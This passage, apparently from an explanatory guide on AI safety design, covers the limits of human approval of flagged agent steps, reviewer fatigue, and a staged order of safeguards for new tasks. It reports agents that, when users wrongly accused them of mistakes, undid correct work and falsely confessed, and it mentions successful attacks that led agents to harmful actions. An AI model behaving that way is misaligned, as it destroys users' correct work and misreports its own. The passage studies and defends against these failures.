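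Human review of flagged steps works only if the reviewer can tell good steps from bad. Suppose 10 of 100 flagged steps are harmful and the reviewer, unable to judge them, approves half at random. About 5 of the 50 approved steps would be harmful, the same 10% as before, and about half the useful steps would be lost. The professionals who first thought move 37 was a mistake would have been in this position. An explanation from the system might help, but it might also be persuasive and wrong.

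Frequent approval requests also tire reviewers. Using recorded runs of an AI agent, Waghmare and Sufi estimated that their rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs. The rules would also have stopped the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule requiring approval before any change would have stopped 18 of the 29, with almost as many requests.

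Requiring an agent to cite evidence can be more useful than requiring the user's confirmation, which offers little protection when the user is mistaken. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents whose users wrongly accused them of making mistakes. The agents often responded by undoing correct work. One safeguard blocked deletions and reversals until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time, and it reduced the severity of false confessions from 37.6 to 21.6. An instruction that accepted only evidence lowered it to 16.3, though the block was better at preventing some other failures.

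### The order for a new task

A designer should begin with the methods that don't depend on anyone foreseeing what the system will do:

1. Move as much of the search as possible into a closed domain. A system can design a molecule freely if a laboratory tests it before any patient takes it.
2. Remove every tool and connection the task doesn't need, and keep a second measure of success that the system never trains on.
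3. Save the earlier state, practise restoring it, and block actions that nobody can reverse.
4. Prove what is provable about the software, and vary the simulator for the physical parts.
5. Add a side-effect penalty for the damage that remains. Start with a price so high that the system does nothing, and lower it until the system just completes the task, so that the first failures are failures to act.
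6. If the system learns plans of many steps and its score is unreliable, train it on approval given in advance. When it is in use, send unusual steps to someone who can judge them.
7. Try the result on a small scale first, as drug developers do in early trials.

The penalty comes late because it is the easiest to get wrong. A robot with no access to the room can't break the vase, even if β is set badly or the vase is missing from the list.

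If a reviewer can't judge an unusual step, the designer should look for a harmless way to test it. If there isn't one and the step could do serious, irreversible harm, the system should use only familiar methods, even if the unusual one might be much better.

"Familiar" then has to describe the whole course of action and its record, not just each step. A hospital in this position should keep to complete treatments that doctors have used with good results, and test the new one in a trial.
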